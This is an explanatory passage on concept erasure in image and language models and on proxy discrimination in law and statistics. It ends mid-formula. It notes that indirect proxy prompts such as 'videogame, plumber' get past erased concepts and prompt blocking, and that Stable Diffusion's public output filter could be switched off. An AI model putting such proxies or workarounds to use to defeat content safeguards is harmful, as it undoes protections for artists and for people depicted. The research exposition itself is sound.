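# Concept erasure in generative models and the proxies that still reach the erased concept

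## Background on generative models, concepts and proxies

Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as an artist's style, a cartoon character or the contents of a book series, while keeping its other abilities. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) erased "Van Gogh style" from Stable Diffusion, a widely used public image model, and then prompted it for a painting of a starry night. The picture was still in Van Gogh's style, although the prompt mentioned neither the painter nor his style. Fuchi and Takagi attribute this to "starry night" and Van Gogh's style occurring together.

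### From a prompt to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which Lu's textbook *Generative Models* (2026) puts at the centre of today's best systems. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture and has a neural network estimate the noise that was added. It then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the next estimate slightly more accurate. To generate a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, subtracts part of what the trained network estimates to be noise, and repeats this step, typically a few dozen times. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture to save computation, and a decoder then converts the result into a full picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues,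 2021) introduced this method.

A second network, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP is trained to give an image and its text similar vectors, so the encoder's vectors reflect which images tend to accompany a phrase as well as the phrase's dictionary meaning.

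Text and picture meet in layers of the denoising network that perform cross-attention. At every step, the network scores each region of the half-finished picture against every token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and feeds the region a mixture of the tokens' contributions in those proportions. In symbols:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

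The rows of $Q$ (queries) come from the regions of the picture, while $K$ and $V$ (keys and values) come from the tokens; $d$ is the length of the vectors and only keeps the scores in a sensible range. The formula treats the subject of the sentence like any other word. In "a jockey at the racetrack", both nouns contribute to the picture, and the small words may too, to a lesser degree. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, an early and much-copied paper, call the cross-attention parameters a gateway to the prompt. Many erasure methods change these parameters.

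One more ingredient, classifier-free guidance, controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had the training program blank out the text at random now and then, so that a single network learns to estimate the noise both with a prompt and without one. At generation time the program obtains both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

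$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, $\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise and $\alpha$ is the guidance strength. With $\alpha = 1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Larger values push the picture further towards everything the network associates with the prompt, including things the user never typed. They also make the pictures somewhat less varied.

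### Predicting the next word

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works on tokens throughout. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training runs through enormous amounts of text and adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets more probability. To write something, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again, so the probability of a whole passage is a product of such steps:

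$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Names have no special role in this procedure either. If a text describes an orphan with a lightning-shaped scar who leaves for a school of wizardry, the most likely continuations come from the Harry Potter books, even if the words "Harry Potter" have not appeared, because text that begins like that is usually about Harry Potter.

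### Why a concept hangs on many words

Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion images with text that Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, gathered from the web. The text is alt text, which is stored in a page's code and read aloud by screen readers for users who cannot see the picture. Much of it does not resemble a careful caption. One image has the text "Sun snow dog" and another has "pink, japan, aesthetic image", while some entries contain product tags or search keywords. The collectors kept an English pair only if CLIP scored its text and image as similar enough, which removed around 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates. This filter checks whether the text suits the image overall, so a caption can pass without naming what is in the picture.

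A training photograph of a horse race may come with text that mentions a jockey but no horse. The network gets a noisy version of the photograph and must estimate the noise. Its estimate will be better if it allows for a horse under the rider, and the only clue in the text is "jockey". Over thousands of such pairs, "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" each become somewhat able to make the network generate a horse. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, add that text encoders often treat a sentence as a bag of words, registering which words are present more than how they relate to each other. On their account, the visual concept is spread across the words that usually surround horses and is not in the token "horse" at all.

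He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, likewise hypothesise that models learn to link a copyrighted character with the words common in descriptions of it. Their best-known example is the prompt "videogame, plumber", two generic terms that produce Nintendo's Mario. They looked for such words by counting how often each one appears in the same document as the character's name, both in LAION's captions and in large text-only collections of the kind used to train language models.

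Adding objects that a prompt implies is usually useful. Someone who types "a jockey at the racetrack" almost certainly wants a horse in the picture, and a model that needed every object spelled out would be a poor one. This behavior becomes a problem only when someone wants the model to stop producing horses.

### Who wants concepts removed

Concepts in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey of the field by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), include artistic styles, objects such as the Eiffel Tower, abstractions such as freedom, and categories such as violence or nudity. A workable definition of a concept is anything a model can depict or describe that someone may want removed. The concept chosen for removal is the target.

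Many concepts are targeted for erasure because of copyright. Users found early on that adding "in the style of" and an artist's name to a prompt gave passable imitations, and several artists sued the makers of Stable Diffusion. Generated characters have also led to lawsuits, at least one of which had ended in damages by 2024, according to He and colleagues. It is less clear how much erasure the law requires. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that U.S. copyright covers the expression in a particular work but not the ideas in it, and that no formula settles when two works are too similar.

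People may want their faces or personal data removed from a model. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives individuals a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Researchers often interpret this right as covering trained models, though Bogen and colleagues stress that this is still debated. Developers want to stop image models from producing sexual and violent imagery, and language models from helping with biological, chemical or computer attacks. The reasons for erasure have hardly changed over the years, and *VisualErase* (2026) again cites copyrighted styles, recognisable identities and explicit content. It also notes that exhaustively filtering web-scale training data remains difficult. Requests to erase a concept therefore tend to come after training, when the model has already learned it.

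### How erasure differs from deleting, blocking and filtering

Developers can't delete training data from a model the way they would delete a record from a database. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can locate one training example in the parameters and remove it; developers can instead train a new model on data without it, at great expense. Machine unlearning developed as a search for cheaper ways to get a similar result. It requires a list of the data to remove, which usually doesn't exist for a concept. Gandikota and colleagues describe their aim as removing something that the model may have learned from a large and unknown part of its training set, such as the look of nudity or a painter's style.

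Xie and colleagues distinguish sharply between unlearning, which targets the influence of data, and erasure, which targets the ability to produce a concept. Other researchers use the terms more loosely. Wang and colleagues write "concept unlearning" for what others call erasure, and "unlearning" is the normal term in work on language models. Bogen and colleagues object that methods that only suppress outputs arguably have nothing to do with unlearning, and would rather class them with the techniques developers use to steer a model's behaviour generally. Here, "unlearning" refers to the wider family of methods.

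Prompt blocking screens what users type and leaves the model unchanged. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 answered requests that named Mario or Batman with a message about its content policy. Checking prompts against a list of names takes little compute, but it misses "videogame, plumber", which suggests Mario without naming him.

An output filter inspects the finished picture instead, so it can in principle catch the target however the user asked for it. Fuchi and Takagi note that such filters produce both false positives and false negatives. A filter for Spiderman must also contain information about Spiderman, so the system as a whole keeps the concept even if the model has lost it. Because a filter is separate from the model, it can be disabled. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, which users could switch off because the code was public.

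Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, present erasure as the proactive alternative to such external filters. If erasure changes the model's parameters, every copy of the model includes the change, which matters most to developers who publish their models for download. However, Kim and Qi also include methods that leave the parameters unchanged and intervene during generation, and anyone who has the original parameters can run the model without the intervention.

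### Aliases, instances, neighbours and proxies

An alias is another expression for the target, such as a nickname, a translation or a paraphrase. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) suggests "the first mouse character by Walt Disney" for Mickey Mouse. An instance is a member or kind of the target. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) argues that someone who erases vehicles presumably wants cars erased too. A neighbour is a distinct concept close to the target that should survive erasure, such as donkey when the target is horse.

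A proxy is an expression that refers to something other than the target but still makes the model produce the target, because the two appear together in the training data. For example, "videogame, plumber" is a proxy for Mario. An ordinary prompt that contains proxies but not the target's name is an indirect prompt. Discrimination law has an older notion of the proxy, as a trait that stands in for race or sex.

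Proxies are difficult to handle because they have meanings of their own that erasure is not meant to remove. The phrase about Disney's first mouse refers only to Mickey Mouse, so it has no other meaning to preserve once he is erased. But a user who asks for a plumber in a video game should still get one after Mario is erased, as long as the plumber is not Mario. Saha and colleagues divide the set $\mathcal{C}$ of all concepts into an erase set $\mathcal{E}$, which holds the target and everything under it, and a preserve set $\mathcal{P} = \mathcal{C} \setminus \mathcal{E}$. A proxy belongs to $\mathcal{P}$ by its meaning, but the model responds to it with a member of $\mathcal{E}$.

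Sorting real expressions into these groups takes judgment. "Starry night" is a proxy for Van Gogh's style when read as a plain description of a sky, but it is also nearly the title of his most famous painting, which would make it an instance. Researchers disagree about simpler words as well. Xue and colleagues include "puppy" among the expressions to erase along with "dog", while Wang and colleagues list it among the neighbours of dog, whose loss they count as damage. A puppy is a dog, so "instance" seems the better label, and scores for how well a method spares "neighbours" may therefore penalise it for erasing instances of the concept.

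### Leakage and collateral damage

Erasure can fail through leakage or collateral damage. Leakage occurs when an indirect prompt still produces the erased concept, as when a model edited to remove horses still shows a jockey riding one. Collateral damage occurs when the model can no longer produce concepts that should have survived, so that a request for a donkey now gives a blur or some other animal. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates collateral damage with an edit that should remove guns but keep cameras, which can resemble guns in shape or setting.

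Terminology varies between papers. Xue and colleagues use the terms "under-erasure" and "over-erasure", and their under-erasure is broader than leakage because it includes aliases and instances that the erasure missed. Saha and colleagues use "attribute leakage" for a different effect, as when erasing a blue couch turns the potted plant beside it blue.

The two failures have overlapping causes. Wang and colleagues observe that related concepts share much of their surrounding vocabulary and, with it, much of the network's internal response. Horses and donkeys, for example, both appear in fields. If an edit targets only the word "horse", prompts that mention a jockey or a saddle can still produce the animal. An edit broad enough to remove those links as well must also change parts of the network's response that the model uses to generate donkeys.

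## What makes one trait a proxy for another in discrimination law

Discrimination law restricts decisions based on protected traits such as race, sex or disability. Banks, employers and insurers therefore usually withhold these traits from the software that scores applicants, a practice computer scientists call blindness. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) reports that researchers have little faith in blindness, because a learning program can effectively recreate the hidden trait from the data it still receives. A similar problem arises when an image model still produces a horse for "jockey" after an edit to the word "horse". Lawyers and philosophers have argued at length over when using a proxy should count as using the protected trait itself.

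### Forbidding one correlate after another

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loans to predict which applicants will have trouble repaying. The data leave out skin colour, but the system relies on postcode, which looks neutral and may correlate with skin colour. In a 2016 article on big data, Barocas and Selbst call such cases "redundant encodings" because other data happen to also encode membership of a protected group.

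*Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) explains that if a regulator forbade the bank to use postcodes too, the program would find another trait that correlates with race, perhaps slightly less well, and if the law forbade that one, it would find another. The program's task is to predict repayment, not to discriminate, but wherever race helps to predict repayment, anything that carries information about race is useful.

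Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, consider proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" when the protected trait helps to predict the outcome and the permitted data don't capture the same information more directly. They expect that banning the obvious proxies would only push the program towards less intuitive ones. The second condition fails if, for example, race predicts repayment only because it correlates with income, and the program already has everyone's income. A proxy for race then adds little to the prediction.

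Proxies that combine several traits are harder to spot. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a school that admitted only boys until a certain year and both sexes afterwards. Once the school has many female graduates, attendance alone reveals little about a person's sex, but everyone who went there and is above a certain age is a man. Weerts and colleagues call such a set of traits a complex proxy. The pair "videogame, plumber" looks like a complex proxy for Mario, since most video games and most plumbers have nothing to do with him.

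Removing everything that correlates with race would also remove much information that a bank may properly consider. Barocas and Selbst warn that these variables often have "demonstrable and justifiable relevance" to the decision, so protecting the group makes all the decisions less accurate. Concept erasure can cause similar collateral damage.

### Correlation, history or intention

The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson separates this practical problem from what she calls the hard proxy problem, which is to explain what makes something a proxy. Hellman, a law professor, describes it using P for the possible proxy, S for the suspect trait that the law protects, and T for the outcome that the decision-maker wants to predict. If a bank uses postcode (P) to predict repayment (T), the problem is to explain when postcode is a proxy for race (S). Concept erasure usually has no separate T, because the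 developer wants to keep S itself, the horse, out of the image.

On the simplest definition, a feature P is a proxy for a protected trait S whenever the two correlate. Tschantz points out that association can be measured in so many ways that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label features as proxies even when they have little to do with the protected trait in general. He prefers to treat how well a feature can stand in for a trait as a matter of degree.

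Prince and Schwarcz count a trait P as a proxy for a trait S only if P's usefulness to the decision-maker comes at least partly from its connection with S, so correlation alone is not enough. They imagine a life insurer whose program charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family connection to these cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. If the insurer's model already included each applicant's genetic predisposition, membership would probably stop predicting anything, so it is a proxy for that predisposition. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if the higher prices fall mostly on Black applicants, because membership would predict claims just as well in a model that included race.

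Hellman accepts that this account handles the Facebook group, and tests it on a second case, which she calls Unintentional Redlining. (Redlining was the practice of refusing to serve neighbourhoods with mostly Black residents.) A bank's program has no information about race and uses postcodes to predict repayment, and as a result the bank turns away disproportionately many Black and Latino borrowers. Hellman concludes that postcode fails the test, even though it seems natural to call it a proxy for race here. Postcode also correlates with wealth and income, so it would still predict repayment in a model that included race.

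Her conclusion depends on a strict reading, in which P's predictive power must come *only* from S. Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part". Under that wording postcode could qualify, but so could many ordinary criteria, and someone would have to decide how much of the predictive power must come from S.

Other accounts depend on how P and S came to be connected. Hellman once proposed, and then criticised, the view that P is a proxy for S if the two correlate because of past discrimination or injustice. Johnson holds a similar view but does not require a present correlation. She asks instead whether the feature picks out the people it does through a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the group. YFile, York University's news site, reports that in a talk she rejected both theories that reduce proxies to correlation and theories that rely on an overly intellectual view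 of people's intentions.

Postcode easily qualifies as a proxy on these accounts, since past discrimination plausibly explains why it correlates with race. The Facebook group does not qualify, because people with a genetic disease in the family would seek each other's company even in a perfectly just society. These accounts also offer little to concept erasure, where the link between jockeys and horses, for example, does not come from injustice.

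The U.S. Supreme Court has focused on intent instead. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), it considered a state law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil-service jobs. The armed forces excluded women from most positions at the time, and 97.7 per cent of veterans were men, according to a government report that Hellman cites. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, puts the share in the relevant population at 98 to 99 per cent. The Court held that the preference was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted it "because of", not merely "in spite of", its effect on women.

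On this view, even a nearly perfect correlation does not make one trait a proxy for another. Neither the Facebook group nor the bank's postcodes would count. Machine learning would involve almost no proxies, because programs have no intentions and their owners rarely tell them to find a stand-in for race.

*Feeney* requires intention, but lawyers still dispute whether intention is enough. For example, after the Supreme Court ruled against racial preferences in university admissions in 2023, a university might favour applicants whose parents did not go to college, in the hope of admitting more Black and Latino students. In a memorandum dated 29 July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi treated this kind of intention as sufficient. She warned recipients of federal money that neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics" are unlawful if an institution designs or applies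 them to advantage or disadvantage people by those characteristics. Her examples include "lived experience" and geographic targeting. The memorandum is the Justice Department's reading of the law, and courts have not settled the question.

### What the label is for

Hellman thinks each of these accounts describes something real and matches one of the ways people use the word "proxy". She sees no criterion for choosing one as the correct description. In her view, people want to know whether the law should treat a decision based on P as if it were based on S. If so, the decision-maker needs the same strong justification as for using S openly. Calling P a proxy in this sense doesn't by itself make the decision wrong.

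She supports this with the example of proxy voting. A club member who can't attend a meeting may appoint another member as her proxy, to vote in her place. The appointment makes that person a proxy, whether or not the two have anything in common. Suppose the rules instead let the club's president choose the proxy, and the absent member has no say in the vote. The rules would still call this person a proxy, but the vote would not deserve to count as the member's own, because the point of voting is to exercise one's own choice. What makes a good proxy therefore depends on the practice in which it is used.

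Hellman traces the disagreement about proxy discrimination to two questions. The first is what it means to treat someone worse "because of" a trait. She imagines an employer who sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously rates a Black candidate lower. If "because of" refers to the employer's own reasons, he has not discriminated by race, and only someone who chooses one trait in order to select by another can discriminate by proxy. If it refers to causes, he has discriminated, and a program can discriminate too.

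Hellman argues that the law protects traits such as race and sex because unequal treatment based on them is especially likely to express contempt for the people it affects. A proxy must therefore be causally connected to the trait, and using it must express a similar message. A program that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex, because excluding them sends much the same message as excluding women. A preference for students whose parents did not go to college is not a proxy for race, even if a university adopts it to increase racial diversity. Postcode in lending is less clear, but she finds it plausible to call it a proxy because people still associate lending by neighbourhood with redlining.

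These verdicts rely on public meanings, which some proxies lack. A combination of two hundred purchases and website visits may predict race very well but mean nothing to anyone. Hellman's general point is easier to apply to concept erasure. Whether a developer should treat "starry night" like "Van Gogh" depends on the reason for removing the style. A developer who wants no imitations of the paintings has to deal with both phrases, while one who has only promised to refuse requests that name an artist can leave "starry night" alone.

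### A proxy for race or a part of it

So far P and S have been separate things. Hellman also considers an employer who refuses to hire wheelchair users. Wheelchair use could be a proxy for disability or part of what disability is. She thinks the distinction makes no practical difference here, since the law should treat the refusal as discrimination against disabled people either way.

The question is harder with race. The philosopher Lily Hu, whose work Hellman discusses, argues that some of the correlations a program finds with the category "Black" help to define the category and reveal what it means socially to be Black. On her view, we have to settle what race is before we can tell whether a program discriminates by race or by something that merely correlates with it.

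*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, makes a related argument from legal history. In the 1920s, U.S. law restricted naturalisation largely to white people. An appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was white, and described him by his caste, ancestry and place of birth. The Supreme Court answered that he was not white and treated this as common knowledge. Officials had used traits now called proxies for race to decide a person's race. If such traits partly make up race, a programmer cannot delete "the effect of race" from a data set and keep race-free versions of the traits.

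According to the article, courts have no consistent way of recognising a racial proxy. They have recognised geographic location and ancestry as proxies, but have declined to recognise pending criminal charges or hairstyles that correlate strongly with race. In *Rogers v. American Airlines* (1981), a hairstyle case Fagan cites, a federal court sided with an airline that had forbidden an employee to wear cornrows. Several states later passed laws in response.

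Hellman's approach makes this dispute less urgent but doesn't settle it. She accepts that some traits might be part of race on a view like Hu's and still fail her test for a proxy. For those traits, a court would have to say what race is. An artist's style raises a similar problem for concept erasure. Swirling skies and thick, visible brushstrokes accompany Van Gogh's style, but they also make up much of it, and it is hard to imagine what an edit that left them all in place would remove.

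### Capacity and use in European law

EU law separates direct discrimination, which treats someone worse because of a protected trait, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to reach a reasonable aim, but it can almost never defend direct discrimination, and a claimant does not have to prove intention. A bank or employer may therefore break the law, however good its business reasons, if its program relies on a proxy in a way that counts as direct discrimination.

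Weerts and colleagues apply two tests, which they take from Tschantz's distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use. Proxy capacity is how well the protected trait, S, can be recreated from the possible proxy, P. Proxy use is how much P influences the program's predictions. Face photographs can reveal skin colour, but a program that recognises faces doesn't necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage.

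For direct discrimination, a proxy must have an "inextricable link" to the protected trait. The EU's Court of Justice has found such a link between pregnancy and sex, and between marriage and sexual orientation in countries where same-sex couples could not marry. British courts require exact correspondence, meaning that everyone who loses out under the criterion must have the protected trait. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men aged 60 to 64 had to pay because of the difference, so the correspondence was exact even though most men were unaffected.

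The Court of Justice has been somewhat less strict about how closely a proxy must match the protected trait. In *WABE*, it held that a workplace ban on all visible signs of religious, political or philosophical belief is not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs may be, because some religions require a head covering. Weerts and colleagues observe that a person might also wear a large sign for political reasons, so wearing one does not correspond exactly to religion.

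They find that courts often ask whether the claimant would have fared better *but for* the protected trait, and conclude that a high correlation is not enough to make one trait a proxy for another. Their example is the Adult dataset, which has records of 48,842 people from the 1994 U.S. census. All 23 people whose native country is Laos are in the category "Asian or Pacific Islander". A court would still be unlikely to accept Laos as a proxy for that category, partly because the sample is so small and partly because the Court of Justice has ruled that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. The category "husband" differs because a husband would have been in another category but for his sex.

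The test of use is easier to meet. P must have had a significant influence on the outcome, but it need not have been the main cause. If P is a single feature, an investigator with access to the program can change it for one applicant and check whether the score changes. Complex proxies are much harder to test this way, because nobody may know which combination of values to change. If P has only a loose or purely statistical connection with S, the claim usually falls under indirect discrimination, and the organisation can try to justify itself.

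Weerts and colleagues offer their two tests as a way to find warning signs, and a program that passes both may still discriminate directly in some other way. The distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use is also useful for concept erasure, where leakage counts as proxy use. Captions that mention jockeys give a model the capacity to infer horses, and later edits to the model don't change what the captions contained.

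### The model with the least proxy power

U.S. statutes go further than the Constitution. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, also prohibits disparate impact, roughly the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. An applicant must show that a practice harms a protected group at a substantially higher rate. The employer can reply that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant wins if the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that the applicant has identified and that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but an executive order cannot repeal Title VII.

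Fagan builds a rule for proxies on that last step. If several models achieve a lawful goal equally well, the decision-maker should use the one with the weakest total proxy power. To estimate it, an analyst combines the strength of each variable's correlation with the protected trait and the variable's importance for predicting the outcome, then adds up the results. Fagan imagines one model that predicts repayment from a credit score, income and age, and another that uses details such as the applicant's device and email address. Both are right 95 per cent of the time, but the first has a proxy power for race of 0.08 and the second has 0.05, so the lender should use the second.

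In another of Fagan's examples, an employer's program recommends 60 men and 40 women when it uses their university subjects, and 50 of each when it does not. The projected profit is $20 million either way. Under Fagan's rule, the employer has to drop university subjects from the program.

The rule only compares models, so it can be applied without deciding whether a given trait *is* a proxy. It is less helpful where removing a proxy makes the predictions worse, or where the model with the least proxy power for sex has more proxy power for race. It also requires a measurable goal that an analyst can hold constant, and Harvard's stated aim of training future leaders, for instance, is too indefinite for that. Fagan suggests that courts might eventually ignore differences in proxy power below a set cap, say 5 per cent.

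Measuring proxy power is a bigger difficulty. Fagan warns that the sum over variables can be inaccurate. For some cases, he proposes the simpler method of adding race to the model and seeing how much more of the variation in the outcome the model explains. If it explains 65 per cent without race and 70 per cent with it, he counts 5 per cent as the influence of race.

The simpler method can fail, as one of his own examples shows. A bank predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, and these two variables explain all the variation solely because they reveal who is divorced. Adding marital status to the model cannot increase the explained variation, so the simpler method would give two perfect proxies a proxy power of zero. The increase reflects only the information about the protected trait that is not already in the model, so it shrinks as the proxies improve.

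No agreed measure had replaced such methods by November 2026, when *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) said it was still unclear how best to measure the relationship between a feature and a protected trait. The paper also objects to a definition that makes a feature's status as a proxy depend on T, because the same postcode could then be a proxy in one prediction task but not in another, regardless of its overall relationship with race.

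## How statistics measures and removes the effect of a proxy

A regression estimates how much each variable contributes to an outcome. When a bank or an insurer leaves a protected trait out of a regression, the trait still affects the outcome, and the estimates for the remaining variables that correlate with it include part of that effect. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

### The weight on a proxy

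Suppose an outcome $Y$ depends on a protected trait $S$, a permitted variable $P$ and chance:

$$Y = b_S S + b_P P + \text{noise}$$

With data on both variables, an analyst can estimate both weights. If the analyst drops $S$, the weight on $P$ becomes

$$b_P + b_S d$$

where $d$ is the slope of $S$ on $P$, the average rise in $S$ when $P$ rises by one. With $b_S = 2$, $b_P = 1$ and $d = 0.6$, the weight on $P$ goes from 1 to 2.2. The extra 1.2 is $S$ under another name.

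These numbers could come from a home insurer. Half of its customers live near a river ($P=1$), and half belong to a protected group ($S=1$). Group members make up 80 per cent of the customers near the river and 20 per cent of the others, which gives the slope of 0.6. Membership adds \$200 a year to a customer's expected claims, and living near the river adds \$100. If the insurer ignores membership, it finds average claims of \$260 near the river and \$40 elsewhere, so it charges riverside customers \$220 more, although living near the river accounts for only \$100 of the difference.

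Researchers who test for discrimination want to know how much $S$ itself affects a decision, so they try to hold the legitimate factors constant. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) calls omitted-variable bias "the rule rather than the exception" in such work. It also describes the opposite error, included-variable bias, in which the analyst controls for a proxy and so hides discrimination that works through it. A postcode can cause either error because it may both carry legitimate information and stand in for race.

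### A remedy that needs the forbidden variable

The insurer could drop the river variable as well. Everyone would then pay \$150, and the price would ignore a real flood risk. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep such a variable without its proxy effect. The analyst fits the model with $S$ included, so that the weight on $P$ excludes the effect of $S$. To make predictions, the analyst then enters the population average of $S$ for everyone.

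Half the insurer's customers are members, so each customer counts as half a member. The premium is \$200 near the river and \$100 elsewhere. Neighbours pay the same whether or not they belong to the group, and the \$100 riverside surcharge equals the cost due to the river.

The remedy makes premiums somewhat less accurate. The root-mean-square gap between a customer's premium and expected claims is \$80 if the insurer simply ignores membership, \$100 under the remedy and \$136 if the insurer drops both variables. Pope and Sydnor likewise present their method as more accurate than banning contentious variables, and illustrate it with data from a U.S. system for profiling unemployed workers.

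After the remedy, members still pay \$180 on average and others \$120, because more members live near the river. Anyone who objects to that difference is objecting to the use of the river variable at all, not to the weight it is given.

Actuaries use a more general version for models that are not linear. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) sets it out, following earlier work by Lindholm and colleagues. Let $\mu(x,s)$ be the expected claims of a customer with permitted features $x$ and protected trait $s$. A model that never receives $s$ in effect charges

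$$\sum_s \mu(x,s)\,\Pr(s \mid x)$$

The factor $\Pr(s \mid x)$ is the implicit guess about the customer's trait. The discrimination-free price replaces it with a distribution that is the same for every customer:

$$\sum_s \mu(x,s)\,\Pr{}^{*}(s)$$

A causal reading of this price depends on assumptions about how the claims arise.

Both versions require data on $S$, so an insurer can remove a proxy's effect only if it collects data on the trait it must not use. The possible legal responses that Prince and Schwarcz discuss include mandatory collection of such data and a duty to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) covers the case where insurers have only a privacy-protected version of the trait.

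Yang and Dobbie, in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, make a similar case for decisions about whom to detain before trial. Nearly all the inputs to the programs used in these decisions correlate with race. Yang and Dobbie propose two statistical corrections that work even if every input does. On data from New York City, both corrections substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained. Yang and Dobbie argue that correcting for proxy effects serves the constitutional principle of equal protection better than leaving race out and accepting those effects.

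Omitted-variable bias also suggests a test for proxies. An auditor can train one model without $S$ and another with it, then check whether the second relies less on $P$. In the insurance example, the weight on $P$ falls from 2.2 to 1, which identifies $P$ as a proxy. Tschantz shows that the test can mislead when two variables are identical copies of the outcome. Ridge regression, which favours small weights, gives each variable a weight of 0.5 when both are present and 1 when only one is, so whichever variable the auditor starts with looks like a proxy for the other. Lasso regression, a related method that favours zero weights, gives unstable results, and either variable may get a weight of zero.

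### Association plus influence

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look for proxies inside the program that makes the decision. A program has proxy use of a protected trait if one of its intermediate results is strongly associated with the trait and influences the final output.

Their main example shows why checking only a program's output can miss its use of a proxy. A bank denies loans to keen applicants from mostly Black postcodes and approves keen applicants from mostly white ones. To hide this, it approves applicants from mostly Black postcodes who show little interest and would probably turn the loan down, and denies similar applicants from mostly white ones. If half of each group is keen, the bank approves half of each group, and a comparison of approval rates finds no difference. But the program contains a step that sorts postcodes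 into mostly Black and mostly white, and the decision depends on that step.

The association has to run in both directions, so the intermediate result must predict the trait and the trait must predict the result. Datta and colleagues measure it with

$$1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

where $X$ is the intermediate result, $Z$ is the protected trait and $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The score is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent. Tschantz illustrates the two-way condition with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. The room is a proxy for sex, but an individual locker is not, since knowing someone's sex says little about which locker they use. A program can still work out the room from the locker, and that intermediate result would be a proxy.

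An auditor measures influence by replacing one person's intermediate result with a randomly chosen person's and recording how often the decision changes. If half the bank's applicants live in mostly Black postcodes, the decision changes half the time.

Datta and colleagues also proved that no definition based only on a model's input-output behaviour can meet four natural requirements at once. One is that replacing a trait with a perfect predictor of it should not make proxy use disappear. Another is that a program whose inputs are independent of the trait should have no proxy use. Such definitions fail because a proxy's effect can cancel out when functions are combined, so Datta and colleagues use a definition that depends on how the program is written. Under it, one program can count as using a proxy while another that makes identical decisions does not.

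Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapt the definition to a model $\hat{Y} = \beta_1X_1 + \dots + \beta_nX_n$. A component $C$ of the model takes some fraction of each term:

$$C = \alpha_1\beta_1X_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_nX_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

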